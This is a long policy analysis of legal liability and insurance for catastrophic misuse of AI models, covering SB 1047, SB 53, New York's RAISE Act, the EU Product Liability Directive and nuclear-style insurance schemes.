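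Before training began, the developer would have had to secure the model against theft, be able to shut the model down, and publish a safety protocol explaining how it would test for critical harms. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause or "materially enable" such a harm, keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. The bill would have banned release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked the developer's compliance every year.

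These were ex ante controls, but no official had to approve a release. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis of an earlier draft, stressed that the bill did not create a licensing system. The developer judged the risk itself and had up to 30 days after release to send the state's Attorney General a statement of compliance. If the Attorney General disagreed with the developer's assessment, a court could order the developer to withdraw a hosted model, but millions of people might already have copies of a model whose weights had been published. The Attorney General could seek a court order before release, but would first have to learn of the danger, perhaps from an employee protected by the bill's whistleblower provisions.

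The Attorney General could also seek a penalty if a violation injured someone, damaged property or created an imminent threat to public safety. The penalty was at most 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30 per cent for a repeat violation. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the first penalty could not exceed $10 million, less than 1 per cent of the losses from the blackout. If the yearly chance of such a disaster were 1 in 1,000, a $10 million penalty would add only $10,000 a year to the developer's expected costs.

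The threat of damages mattered much more because the bill did not cap them. The Attorney General could also seek punitive damages, but only under California's existing rules, which require malice, oppression or fraud. The bill did not specify whose losses the damages would cover or how victims would share them. Victims could still bring their own suits under existing law.

Liability under SB 1047 depended mostly on whether the developer had taken reasonable care. A court would consider the quality of the developer's safety protocol, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with the protocols of companies with similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. None of these was conclusive. Courts treat industry practice similarly in ordinary negligence cases, but under the bill the protocol would already be public when the lawsuit began.

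The bill dealt with only part of the judgment-proof problem. If related companies had deliberately and unreasonably arranged their corporate structure to avoid paying, a court could make all of them liable. But the bill did not require insurance or a minimum level of assets.

### Responsibility for other people's versions

Under the bill, a developer's duties extended to "derivatives" of its model. These included exact copies, copies combined with other software, and copies that someone had fine-tuned (trained further on new data). A person who fine-tuned a model became its new developer only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ calculations and cost more than $10 million. Otherwise, the original developer remained responsible.

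At mid-2024 prices, the threshold for taking over the original developer's duties was higher than $10 million. Lee put the cost of 10²⁶ calculations at roughly $100 million, so reaching the threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ would have cost about $30 million. Someone could therefore have spent $20 million making Meta's model better at hacking without taking over Meta's duties.

Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), which defends the bill, reports that people could strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. The Assembly committee noted that a little fine-tuning can change a model, citing OpenAI's finding that its models began to behave differently after about 200,000 tokens, or short pieces of text. Leaked figures suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. The committee doubted that a developer could guarantee a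 model's safety if someone fine-tuned it with nearly a third of the computing power used to train it.

The final definition of a fine-tuned copy was also badly drafted. On one reading, it covered only copies whose fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million, which would have excluded the $2.50 attack. A court would probably have rejected that reading, because the bill required developers to test for the effects of removing safeguards and required courts to interpret the bill liberally.

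SB 1047 limited developers' responsibility for what people did with their models, in part through an exclusion for publicly available information. Nathan Calvin, who worked for one of the bill's sponsors, explains in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that this exclusion would not cover a model that combined obscure virology papers into instructions for a weapon. He adds that a developer would not be liable if the attackers could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch.

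The duty to shut a model down applied only to copies the developer controlled. The duty to make harm traceable also covered other people's versions, but only as far as reasonably possible. Ben Brooks, then head of public policy at Stability AI, which publishes image-generating models, thought even that was too much. In *California's AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech* (2024), he compared it to asking a paper company to monitor what its customers write.

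### Anthropic's case for liability after harm

In July 2024, the draft bill still let the state seek large penalties before anyone had suffered harm. It also created a new body, the Frontier Model Division, to issue safety guidance. Anthropic (2024) objected to both in a letter to the Assembly's appropriations committee. It argued that nobody yet knew the best ways to prevent a catastrophe, so the state might require the wrong ones. Anthropic's own safety policy had taken months to write, and applying it to a product for the first time had exposed many ambiguities.

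Anthropic wanted companies to design and publish their own safety protocols. Under its proposal, before any harm occurred, the state would punish companies mainly for failing to follow their protocols or lying about them. If a catastrophe happened and weaknesses in a developer's protocol had materially contributed to it, the developer would share liability even if someone else had misused the model.

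The letter explained why AI developers should face liability that computer makers do not. If a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, the manufacturer could not realistically have prevented it, but an AI developer can train a model to refuse to help. This argument is weaker for published weights, since anyone who downloads them can undo the training. The developer can still withhold the weights, but that sacrifices much more than teaching a model to refuse.

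Anthropic also thought its plan should appeal to companies that doubted the danger, because they could decline to guard against it "at their own peril". But if a sceptical company causes more harm than it can pay for, other people bear most of the loss.

Wiener amended the bill in August. He adopted some of Anthropic's main requests and rejected others.

| What Anthropic requested | What the final bill did |
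|---|---|
| Sharply limit enforcement before harm | Limited penalties to cases of harm or imminent threat, but still allowed court orders before harm |
| Make the quality of the safety protocol a factor in judging reasonable care | Adopted this |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolished it, but gave some of its powers to an existing agency |
| Set the fine-tuning line at $10 million or 10 per cent of the original model's cost, whichever was greater | Added the $10 million figure but not the percentage |
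| Allow 15 days to report safety incidents | Kept the limit of 72 hours |
| Remove the duty of cloud companies to check customers who might train large models | Kept the duty |

The amendments also removed the penalty of perjury for false statements to the state, and replaced a duty to provide "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty of reasonable care. Courts had much more experience with the reasonable care standard. Brookings expected the change to produce more legal certainty and probably less rigorous safety work.

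Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom on 21 August that the bill was now about halfway between the original and the company's proposal. Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain of this. The company still worried that the state could set binding rules for auditors and seek court orders before any harm occurred.

Brookings was more concerned that the amendments had weakened the bill, and wrote that the Attorney General could now sue only when critical harm was imminent or had already happened. But the final text also allowed court orders before critical harm was imminent, as Anthropic had noticed, and penalties for violations that injured a single person.

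### Why publishers of weights objected

Most critics spoke of "open-source" AI, which usually meant models with published weights. Some supported the bill's aims. Mozilla (2024), which makes the Firefox browser, wrote to Wiener with two other organisations asking for changes to protect the open-source community. Others thought amendments could not fix the bill. A coalition letter on the website of the International Center for Law & Economics (2024) described the June draft as a gradual "phasing out" of open-source AI near the frontier.

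A company that becomes liable for its customers' conduct can normally supervise them, withdraw its product or raise the price to cover the risk, but a developer that has published a model's weights can do none of these. Brooks noted that people had downloaded Llama 3 more than eight million times in a month, and Meta could not take those copies back. The law professor Mark Lemley, in Stanford Law School's *Is a "Rogue AI" Catastrophe Coming?*, considered it essentially impossible for such developers to track what people change.

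Better safeguards would not help much either. Andrew Ng wrote that no defence was known against fine-tuning that removes a model's safety training. In *Blenders Versus Bombs, or Why California's Proposed AI Law is Bad for Everyone*, Ng (2024) compared models with electric motors, which people can put into blenders, dialysis machines or guided bombs. He argued that if motor makers had to pay whenever someone used a motor to do harm, they would close down or make motors too weak to be useful.

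Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, argued in a letter that developers would naturally stop publishing models if the original developer were liable for misuse (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She added that small companies that could not afford to train their own models would lose access to good ones. She cited a July 2024 federal report that advised the government to monitor models with published weights but not yet restrict them.

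The objection is strongest when the benefits of publication go mainly to other people. The safeguards in the earlier calculations cost $30 million a year and reduce expected annual harm from $100 million to $20 million. Suppose they work on a hosted model but are useless once the weights are public, so a developer that publishes doesn't buy them. Harm and safeguards cost society $50 million a year if the developer hosts the model and $100 million if it publishes the weights. Publication is worthwhile for society if its extra benefits exceed the difference of $50 million a year.

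Now suppose those benefits are $70 million, but the developer receives only $10 million of them because it earns nothing when people download or run the model. Society would gain $20 million a year from publication. A developer that had to pay for all $50 million of the harm would lose $40 million, so it would keep the weights private. If the total benefits were only $40 million, keeping the weights private would be the right decision, and liability would encourage it.

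A negligence rule can avoid the first mistake if the court counts benefits to everyone. SB 1047 banned only "unreasonable" risks, which suggests that a court could have counted them, but the bill's four factors for judging reasonable care did not mention benefits. Lee thought it was hard to predict whether Meta could win by arguing that a model's benefits outweighed its risks. He expected cautious lawyers to advise the company not to publish.

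In *SB 1047 is Amended*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball worried that the bill would in effect impose strict liability, especially on developers of open models. He had hoped that a developer would be largely protected if its safety plan matched its competitors', but the final bill made the plan only one of the things a court could consider. He also criticised the yearly statement to the Attorney General, in which a developer had to assess whether its precautions might fail. A developer that published its weights would have to admit that its model was less secure than a hosted one, and Ball expected opponents to use that admission against it.

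Ball also argued that open-source software had succeeded partly because its licences disclaim liability. SB 1047 would have voided any contract term that waived liability under the bill, or shifted it to someone else in exchange for using the model. But a licence could not have bound the residents of the blacked-out city anyway, because they had not agreed to it. The bill's more important effect would have been to stop a developer that published weights from requiring the companies using them to cover its legal costs.

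### How the bill's defenders replied

Some of the best-known criticisms concerned the shutdown duty. In an article for Fortune, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li (2024) warned that a "kill switch" would devastate the open-source community, because programmers would not build on a model that its developer could delete. She added that computer science students and university researchers depend on open models.

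Wiener replied to critics that the duty applied only to models in the developer's possession. The bill's text at the time was less clear. One passage limited the duty to copies the developer controlled, but another referred to any covered model. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm that invests in open-source AI, had pointed this out in a letter to Wiener. The August amendments added the missing limit, so this criticism does not apply to the bill that Newsom vetoed.

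The firm also objected that a proposed advisory committee on open-source AI could only add to open-source developers' burdens. The final bill dropped the committee and gave the open-source community a seat on the board that would approve the state's safety guidance.

Li also wrote that no developer could predict every possible use of its model. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus answered in an open letter that the bill required developers only to consider a few kinds of extreme harm and take reasonable precautions against them. His reply is persuasive for hosted models, but knowing which harms to prevent doesn't give a developer that publishes weights a safeguard that will survive fine-tuning.

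Other defenders accepted that the bill might stop some releases. *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024) reports the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's argument that open models could cause irreversible harm, and that a licence term forbidding illegal activity would not prevent it. Bengio (2024) wrote in Fortune that the bill would also encourage safety research. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz told Lee that if the bill stopped a company from publishing a model, that was a sign the company should have been stopped.

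On this view, developers should be more careful before publishing a model because they can't recall it. That makes sense if the model is as dangerous as Bengio fears, but Ball disagreed mainly about the danger. He wrote that if companies were likely to publish models that made catastrophes easy, something like the amended SB 1047 would be among the lightest ways to respond, but in 2024 he saw no good evidence of such a danger. Later evidence on uplift, such as the AI agent that solved every simulated attack for less than $20 in total, makes that position harder to defend.

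Wiener's most important reply was that people could already sue a careless developer under ordinary tort law. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson agreed, writing in *In Support of SB 1047* that the right to sue after a catastrophe presumably existed already and that the bill made it clearer. Brookings concluded that the bill would discourage open releases only to the extent that it required more care than existing law did.

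Andreessen Horowitz answered that existing liability was limited, because contracts govern most software and courts often bar negligence claims for purely economic loss. But those rules do little to protect a developer from claims by strangers who suffer physical injuries. The firm argued more convincingly that the bill's large penalties and the state's power to seek court orders went beyond ordinary tort law.

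The bill would also have made developers' existing liability more certain. Without it, a judge could end a case by ruling that the developer owed the victims no duty, as judges did in the fertiliser cases. SB 1047 would have given developers a statutory duty to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms. A Lawfare article described this as a step towards negligence claims against developers, though it argued that courts could allow such claims without new legislation.

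This would have mattered most to developers that publish weights. They could already be liable in theory, but they had good arguments that they owed strangers no duty and that a criminal's modifications broke the causal link between the release and the harm. The bill would have made those arguments much weaker, at least in a suit by the Attorney General. Opponents therefore had reason to expect more liability in practice, even if Wiener was right that the standard of care was an old one.

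In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil called the bill's liability rules reasonable but argued that the most advanced developers should also face strict liability. He wrote that building a model should still be profitable if it can be expected to do more good than harm. That does not hold for the $70 million example above, where most of the benefits go to people other than the developer.

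### The veto and the narrower laws that followed

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of Wiener's next bill, reproduces much of the governor's veto message. Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill imposed strict standards on large models even when people used them for basic tasks, and that it did not consider whether a system operated in a risky setting.

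Newsom agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected mainly to SB 1047's choice of which models to regulate, and he did not reject the idea of making developers pay for misuse. Those objections could even support a broader law than SB 1047. But after the veto, he appointed a group of experts, with Li as one of its three leaders, to study the subject. Wiener then based a much narrower bill on the group's report.

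Newsom signed that bill, SB 53, in September 2025. It is mainly a disclosure law.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations costing over $100 million | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, if their yearly revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Size of harm | Mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage in most categories | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage |
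| Safety plan | Must meet a standard of reasonable care | Developer chooses the content but must publish and follow the plan |
| Release with unreasonable risk | Banned | Not banned |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Reports of serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Highest penalty | 10 per cent of training cost, then 30 per cent | $1 million |
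| Damages for victims' losses | Attorney General could seek them | No provision |

SB 53 resembles the first two parts of Anthropic's 2024 proposal, which were to publish a safety plan and be honest about it. It leaves out the third, liability when a poor plan contributes to a catastrophe, but Anthropic supported the bill anyway. Newsom had complained that SB 1047 focused on large models, yet SB 53 kept the same threshold of 10²⁶ calculations and reserved most duties for companies with large revenues.

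SB 53 also covers fewer kinds of misuse. It includes expert-level help with a biological or other unconventional weapon, but it counts a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. The blackout attack could qualify if the attackers had given an AI agent a target and left it to work alone, but not if they had directed each step, even though the city would have suffered the same losses. SB 1047 would have covered both cases.

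SB 53 is much less demanding for developers that publish weights than SB 1047 would have been. It does not require them to take reasonable care over other people's versions of their models, to be able to shut a model down, or to make its outputs traceable. They must still publish information about each new model, and the largest companies must follow their own safety plans. Victims can still sue for negligence and use a published plan as evidence of what the company considered careful, but they will have to persuade a court that the developer owed them a duty of care.

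New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning death or serious injury to at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after legislators agreed to amendments that dropped the ban and brought the act close to SB 53. The amended act kept the 72-hour limit for reporting incidents and set penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It did not create a right for victims to sue.

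California and New York kept SB 1047's requirements for safety plans and incident reports, but dropped the parts that would have done most to discourage developers from publishing dangerous weights. A $1 million penalty is too small to affect a developer's decision to publish, and neither law lets the state stop a release because the model is too dangerous. Both states have left deterrence mostly to ordinary tort law, under which duty and causation are uncertain.

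### Two later rules for published weights

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, proposed a much stricter rule in the ARCH Act, a model bill for legislators to adopt. The bill would make developers strictly liable for foreseeable catastrophic harm for five years after they release a model. Everyone in the chain of development, including companies that modify the model, could share the liability.

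The time limit partly answers the complaint that publishers of weights cannot recall their models. A developer would know when its liability ended, even though copies would still exist. If publication created $100 million of expected harm each year, a developer able to pay in full would face $500 million of expected liability over five years and nothing afterwards. Victims of an attack in the sixth year could not rely on strict liability. This loss may matter little if newer models have made the old one irrelevant, but it would matter a great deal if the old model were still the most dangerous one available for download.

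Sharing liability also addresses the complaint that, under SB 1047, someone could spend $20 million making a model more dangerous without taking over the original developer's duties. It works best when a company that can afford to pay damages modified the model. If an anonymous hobbyist removed the safeguards, the victims bear the hobbyist's share of the loss unless the law makes the original developer pay it, and such a law would be open to Ng's objection about motor makers.

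Strict liability also makes the problem of public benefits worse. A court applying SB 1047 might have excused a careful publication because of its value to researchers and small companies. Under the ARCH Act, the developer would owe damages for a foreseeable catastrophe no matter how valuable the publication was. As in the $70 million example, it would have a financial incentive to keep the weights private, unless governments paid for the benefits in some other way.

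The European Union has taken nearly the opposite approach. Its revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects in products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but exempts non-commercial open-source software. If a company builds exempt software into a product it sells, the company can be liable for a defect in the free component, but the volunteer who wrote it is not.

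This protects hobbyists and many researchers, and it puts the cost on businesses that earn money from the software and can test it before selling it. It does little about catastrophic misuse, because attackers can download the weights without buying anyone's product. In the blackout case, if a non-commercial publisher released the weights, the man whose breathing machine failed may have no commercial software manufacturer to sue.

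The exemption is less certain for a large company that publishes weights to attract customers or weaken its competitors. A court might decide that giving the model away was part of the company's commercial activity. It might also decide that a model is not free and open-source software if its licence restricts who may use it or how. Even if the exemption did not apply, victims would have to prove that the model was defective. The directive also compensates only individuals, so the electricity company could not use it to recover its own losses.

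Liability under the ARCH Act would depend on whether the developer could foresee a catastrophe, while liability under the directive depends first on whether the developer supplied the model commercially. A university that published a model able to help novices attack power grids could therefore owe enormous damages under the ARCH Act and nothing under the directive. The directive's exemption suits ordinary software, whose defects usually harm the people who choose to use it, but it is harder to justify for a model that strangers can use to attack a city.

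## Whether insurers can pay for and police the risk

In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks existing liability laws would work better than new AI rules. That approach needs a developer or an insurer who can pay the damages. Whether either can pay depends on the size of the harm and on which developer is held liable.

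### Who could pay today

Anthropic published its finances in late 2026 as it prepared to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports quarterly revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. The net loss was $23.3 billion, mostly from an accounting charge on notes that convert into shares. At the end of September, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. It had also promised to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on computing. About $70 billion of that is due within a year (Associated Press, *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*, 2026).

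The table compares three sizes of harm with that $146.6 billion, ignoring new revenue and everyday costs.

| Damages | Share of Anthropic's available money | Left after paying the damages and the $70 billion due within a year |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.7 per cent | $75.6 billion |
| $20 billion | 14 per cent | $56.6 billion |
| $100 billion | 68 per cent | A shortfall of $23.4 billion |

The Next Web reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had taken in $10 billion in the third quarter, with an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. At that rate, damages of $1 billion would equal about nine days of revenue, $20 billion about six months, and $100 billion two and a half years. OpenAI would probably need its investors' help to pay the larger sums.

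Even the $146.6 billion overstates what victims could collect from Anthropic. Part of it is a credit line, and banks may refuse to lend to a company that has just caused a catastrophe. The company's spending commitments could also reduce the victims' share in a bankruptcy. It could cancel its computing contracts, but the suppliers could then claim damages for breach, and unsecured suppliers would be paid the same percentage of their claims as injured people. Suppose the company had $90 billion left and owed $100 billion to victims and $200 billion to suppliers. Each group would get 30% of what it was owed, so the victims would collect $30 billion.

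A company's market value is an even worse guide to what it could pay victims, because it depends on expected profits, which a catastrophe would reduce just when victims needed the money. A developer worth $500 billion might lose customers after an attack, leaving a business worth $80 billion. If it owes victims $100 billion, new investors will stay away, because the first $20 billion they put in would go to victims. Existing shareholders can lose their shares but don't have to pay the company's debts.

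Many of an AI company's assets are also hard to sell. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, points out that they are largely algorithms, reputation and skilled staff, and that Californian law lets staff leave for a competitor. The model itself might sell for a good price, but a court may not want to auction a model that has just been used to black out a city.

### What makes a risk insurable

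An insurer prefers to cover many similar risks whose losses happen independently. Suppose it covers 10,000 houses, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $300,000 fire in a given year. It expects ten fires a year, and if it collects enough to pay for twenty, it will run short about once in 600 years.

Suppose an insurer covers five AI developers, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance a year of causing a $100 billion catastrophe. The expected loss is $500 million a year, but if the insurer charged only that, one catastrophe would use up 200 years of premiums. European rules require insurers to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. A catastrophe in this example would happen about once in 200 years, so it is at the limit of what the rules require insurers to prepare for.

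The five risks aren't independent either. A technique that defeats one model's safeguards may work on others. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors it could suffer from a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI, even if its own models did no harm. The insurer might also cover the hospitals, homes and factories that lost power, and would then face claims from both the developer and the victims of the same attack.

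Insurers also need to estimate the odds. Trout finds that they price uncertain risks fairly well if they know those risks exist. Life insurers had modelled pandemics and coped reasonably well with COVID-19, while business-interruption insurers had not considered a long lockdown and lost heavily. Cyber insurers coped with the NotPetya attack of 2017, which cost them about $3 billion, and paid out only 32 cents in claims for each dollar of premium that year. But they had protected themselves with low coverage limits and many exclusions.

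Everyone in the industry knows that criminals might misuse AI, so by this reasoning insurers could put a rough price on the risk, but the odds change quickly. If an insurer had used the UK trial of simulated cyberattacks to price a one-year policy in January 2026, its price would have been badly wrong by April, when an AI agent solved them all.

Catastrophic misuse has no natural maximum loss. One study Trout lists estimated that a cyberattack on the US power grid could cause up to $1 trillion in economic damage over five years. An insurer can still limit its own loss by capping what the policy pays. The cap makes the risk insurable, but leaves the developer or the victims to bear the rest of the harm.

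Finally, the policyholder must not have intended the loss. A developer can in principle insure itself against a stranger's crime, but the insurer might refuse to pay if the developer had published model weights while expecting that particular harm. California and New York also bar insurers from paying punitive damages, so Weil's proposed awards would fall on the developer alone.

### What developers can buy

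Several ordinary business policies might cover some harm from AI. General liability insurance covers injuries and property damage, and technology errors insurance covers faulty products and services. Few of these policies mentioned AI in 2025. American courts usually interpret an unclear policy in the customer's favour, which gives insurers a reason to exclude AI explicitly. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

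Older exclusions already rule out coverage for most catastrophes. Trout thinks existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure, which would rule out the blackout. The policies also cap the payout for a single mistake, however many people sue. If the cap is $5 million and one mistake leads to 50 lawsuits, the insurer pays at most $5 million in total.

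New companies such as Armilla and Testudo, and established ones such as Munich Re, sell specialist AI insurance. It mostly covers small and medium losses when a product fails its customers, rather than the damage from someone misusing AI to attack a city.

Large developers have struggled to buy much more. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had bought up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, though one of its sources put the figure much lower. Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover a $1.5 billion copyright settlement (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). The company has also promised to cover some other parties' losses without limit, and those parties could compete with victims for the same money. Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe incident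 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*).

Insurers told Trout that a few of them might sell up to a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, at an annual premium of 6 to 10 per cent of the maximum payout. He expects the market to fail much beyond $500 million. At those rates, a developer would pay $18 million to $30 million a year for $300 million of cover. If the annual chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, the insurer would expect to pay out only $300,000 a year, so the premium would be 60 to 100 times the expected loss. A developer facing the $30 million premium could instead spend that money on the safeguards from the earlier example and prevent $80 million of expected harm.

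### The $20 billion test

Trout estimates that no company has more than about $20 billion of accident insurance across all its policies. American property and casualty insurers have about $1.1 trillion of spare capital, but that capital also has to back their policies on homes, cars and businesses. Trout therefore asks which developers could pay $20 billion themselves. If they all could, insurance would do little about the judgment-proof problem.

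Trout concluded in 2025 that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay, that many start-ups could not, and that Anthropic and OpenAI might manage it by raising more money. Anthropic now clearly belongs in the first group. Mowshowitz (2026) calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that it had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion. Smaller developers are still much less able to pay. Trout put the 2025 revenue of Mistral, a French company that publishes weights, at about $30 million. Even if that had grown twentyfold, $20 billion would equal 33 years of revenue.

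Trout had expected the judgment-proof problem to be the main reason for compulsory insurance, but he concluded that it wasn't. He doubts that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents. He thinks other pressures matter more: companies are racing for customers, safety research costs the company that does it and helps its competitors, one careless developer can ruin the whole industry's reputation, and founders tend to be overconfident.

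The test shows that insurance can't add much to what the biggest developers could pay. Those developers still might not be able to pay for every catastrophe, because Trout chose $20 billion as the limit of what insurers might cover, and a harm could be five or fifty times larger. Commercial insurance can't solve the judgment-proof problem for harms that large.

### When an insurer can act as a regulator

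An insurer that may have to pay for a catastrophe has a reason to prevent it. It can inspect developers, make them pay part of any loss, refuse to cover them until they adopt a safeguard, or charge careful ones less. Cyber insurers already require many customers to use a second login check as well as a password. Some insurers also pay for safety research or lobby for stricter laws, as American car insurers did for airbags.

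Insurance weakens a company's reason to take care, because someone else pays for its mistakes. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurance makes the public safer only if the insurer's supervision reduces risk more than moral hazard increases it.

Lower premiums alone may not persuade developers to adopt safeguards. Suppose a law required a developer to carry $2 billion of catastrophe cover. If the chance of a full payout were 1 in 1,000 each year, the insurer's expected loss would be $2 million a year. If safeguards costing $30 million cut that loss to $400,000, the insurer could lower the premium by $1.6 million a year, which would not be enough to persuade the developer to buy them.

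If the insurer charged 6 per cent of the maximum payout because it was unsure of the risk, the premium would be $120 million. Cutting that by four fifths would save the developer $96 million, more than enough to justify the safeguards. The insurer can therefore influence the developer through price mostly because it charges extra for uncertainty. If it became confident that the chance was 1 in 1,000 and lowered the premium to match, the discount would be too small, and it would have to make the safeguards a condition of cover.

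Insurers can also save money without making anyone safer. Trout cites work by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that cyber insurers hire lawyers who conceal damning information, which reduces the damages but makes future harm more likely. Under negligence law, an insurer that covered every developer might also prefer low standards. Courts judge care partly by what the rest of the industry does, so better practice by one customer would make the others look careless. Trout favours strict liability partly because insurers would have less to gain from such tactics.

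Misuse is particularly hard to police because insurers cannot control criminals, who change their methods when defences improve. An insurer can at least require the developer of a hosted model to check customers and monitor requests, but if the developer publishes the weights, the insurer can inspect the model only before release.

The details of an insurance mandate would therefore matter a good deal. Trout warns against a broad requirement for many companies to carry perhaps $100 million of cover with the usual exclusions. Insurers would compete for this business, exclude catastrophes, and learn about the other risks only as claims came in. The largest developers would use captives, insurance companies they own, so nobody independent would supervise them.

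He would instead require only the few most advanced developers to buy at least $2 billion of cover each, for named catastrophes, from a financially strong insurer that none of them owns alone. Since the market probably wouldn't supply this cover, the government would encourage developers to set up a mutual, an insurer that its customers own together. If the developers refused, the government would make insurance companies form a pool and charge more.

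This would barely change how much Anthropic could pay, since $2 billion is about 1.4 per cent of the money it could already draw on. It would be useful because it would create a group of specialists whose only job was to study and reduce catastrophic risk. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, though the company did not fund his paper. He admits that private supervision might discourage governments from building their own expertise.

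### How nuclear insurance works

The main model for such schemes is the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957. Insurers would not cover the full damage a reactor might do, and companies were reluctant to build reactors without protection from lawsuits.

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's own policy | American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies | $500 million for each site |
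| The industry's pool | Every reactor operator in the country, after an accident | Up to about $158 million for each reactor, or $15 billion from about 95 reactors |
| Anything above these | Nobody automatically; Congress decides | No fixed amount |

Operators pay into the industry's pool only if an accident costs more than the first policy covers. They then pay at most about $25 million a year for each reactor, so collecting the full $15 billion would take more than six years. A small surcharge for claims and legal costs can bring the two layers to a little over $16 billion, which is also the limit on liability. If an accident caused $100 billion of damage, victims would have to ask Congress for the other $84 billion or so.

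The act also channels liability through the operator's policy, which covers anyone legally responsible for an accident, including the reactor's designer, so victims can collect from the same fund whoever was at fault. Many other countries go further and allow victims to sue only the operator. In the United States, operators give up most of their defences after an accident that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission classes as extraordinary, which makes their liability close to strict.

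According to Trout, American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts its premiums to what the inspectors find. But neither this supervision nor the industry's pool, which Congress had added four years earlier, prevented the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators owed nothing to the pool until after an accident, and they did not start policing one another effectively until Three Mile Island had harmed them all.

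Nuclear operators then founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares good practice, and a mutual insurer that requires its customers to belong to the institute. The institute once got two senior executives removed by taking its ignored warnings to their company's board and the government regulator. The regulator could also revoke an operator's licence, so insurance was never the only source of pressure.

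An AI pool would have far fewer members. Six developers would each have to pay $2.5 billion to raise $15 billion. Anthropic could afford that, but a small developer could not, and the others would have to cover its share or the pool would fall short. One advantage of a small pool is that each member would have more to lose from a competitor's carelessness and fewer competitors to watch.

Price-Anderson also excludes losses from acts of war. If an AI scheme copied that exclusion, a foreign government's hackers could cause the kind of catastrophe the scheme was meant to cover, and the victims might get nothing from it.

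### Limited, strict and exclusive liability

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes adapting the nuclear rules to what he calls "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. A law might define them by the size of the loss, the type of weapon or the kind of target. The developer would be strictly liable for these events up to a limit, would not share that liability with anyone else, and would have to carry insurance.

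Bankruptcy already limits what careless developers pay, so a cap on liability need not protect them further. Trout would set the cap well above what a developer could pay by itself and require insurance to cover the difference. He suggests that raising the cap much beyond $200 billion would only make developers reduce their activity, without making them take more care.

His later estimate of what insurers can cover undermines this plan. If they can cover at most $20 billion, a $200 billion limit leaves $180 billion for the developer to pay. After a $100 billion catastrophe, even Anthropic would struggle to pay the remaining $80 billion, since it had only $76.6 billion beyond its commitments for the next year.

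Making one party liable keeps premiums down, because insurers don't have to set money aside for several defendants over the same event. It also spares victims a dispute over which company was at fault. But other companies lose a reason to be careful. If someone spent $20 million making a published model better at hacking, the original developer would still be liable for all the resulting damage. Exclusive liability is easier to defend for a hosted model, where the developer controls most of the safeguards, than for weights that anyone can change.

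### The government as insurer of last resort

Trout also proposes that the government charge developers in advance for insuring losses that no private insurer could cover. Governments usually help after a disaster whether or not they promised to, so developers already have a kind of free insurance. The charge would be the fee on large training runs that Trout prefers to Weil's punitive damages.

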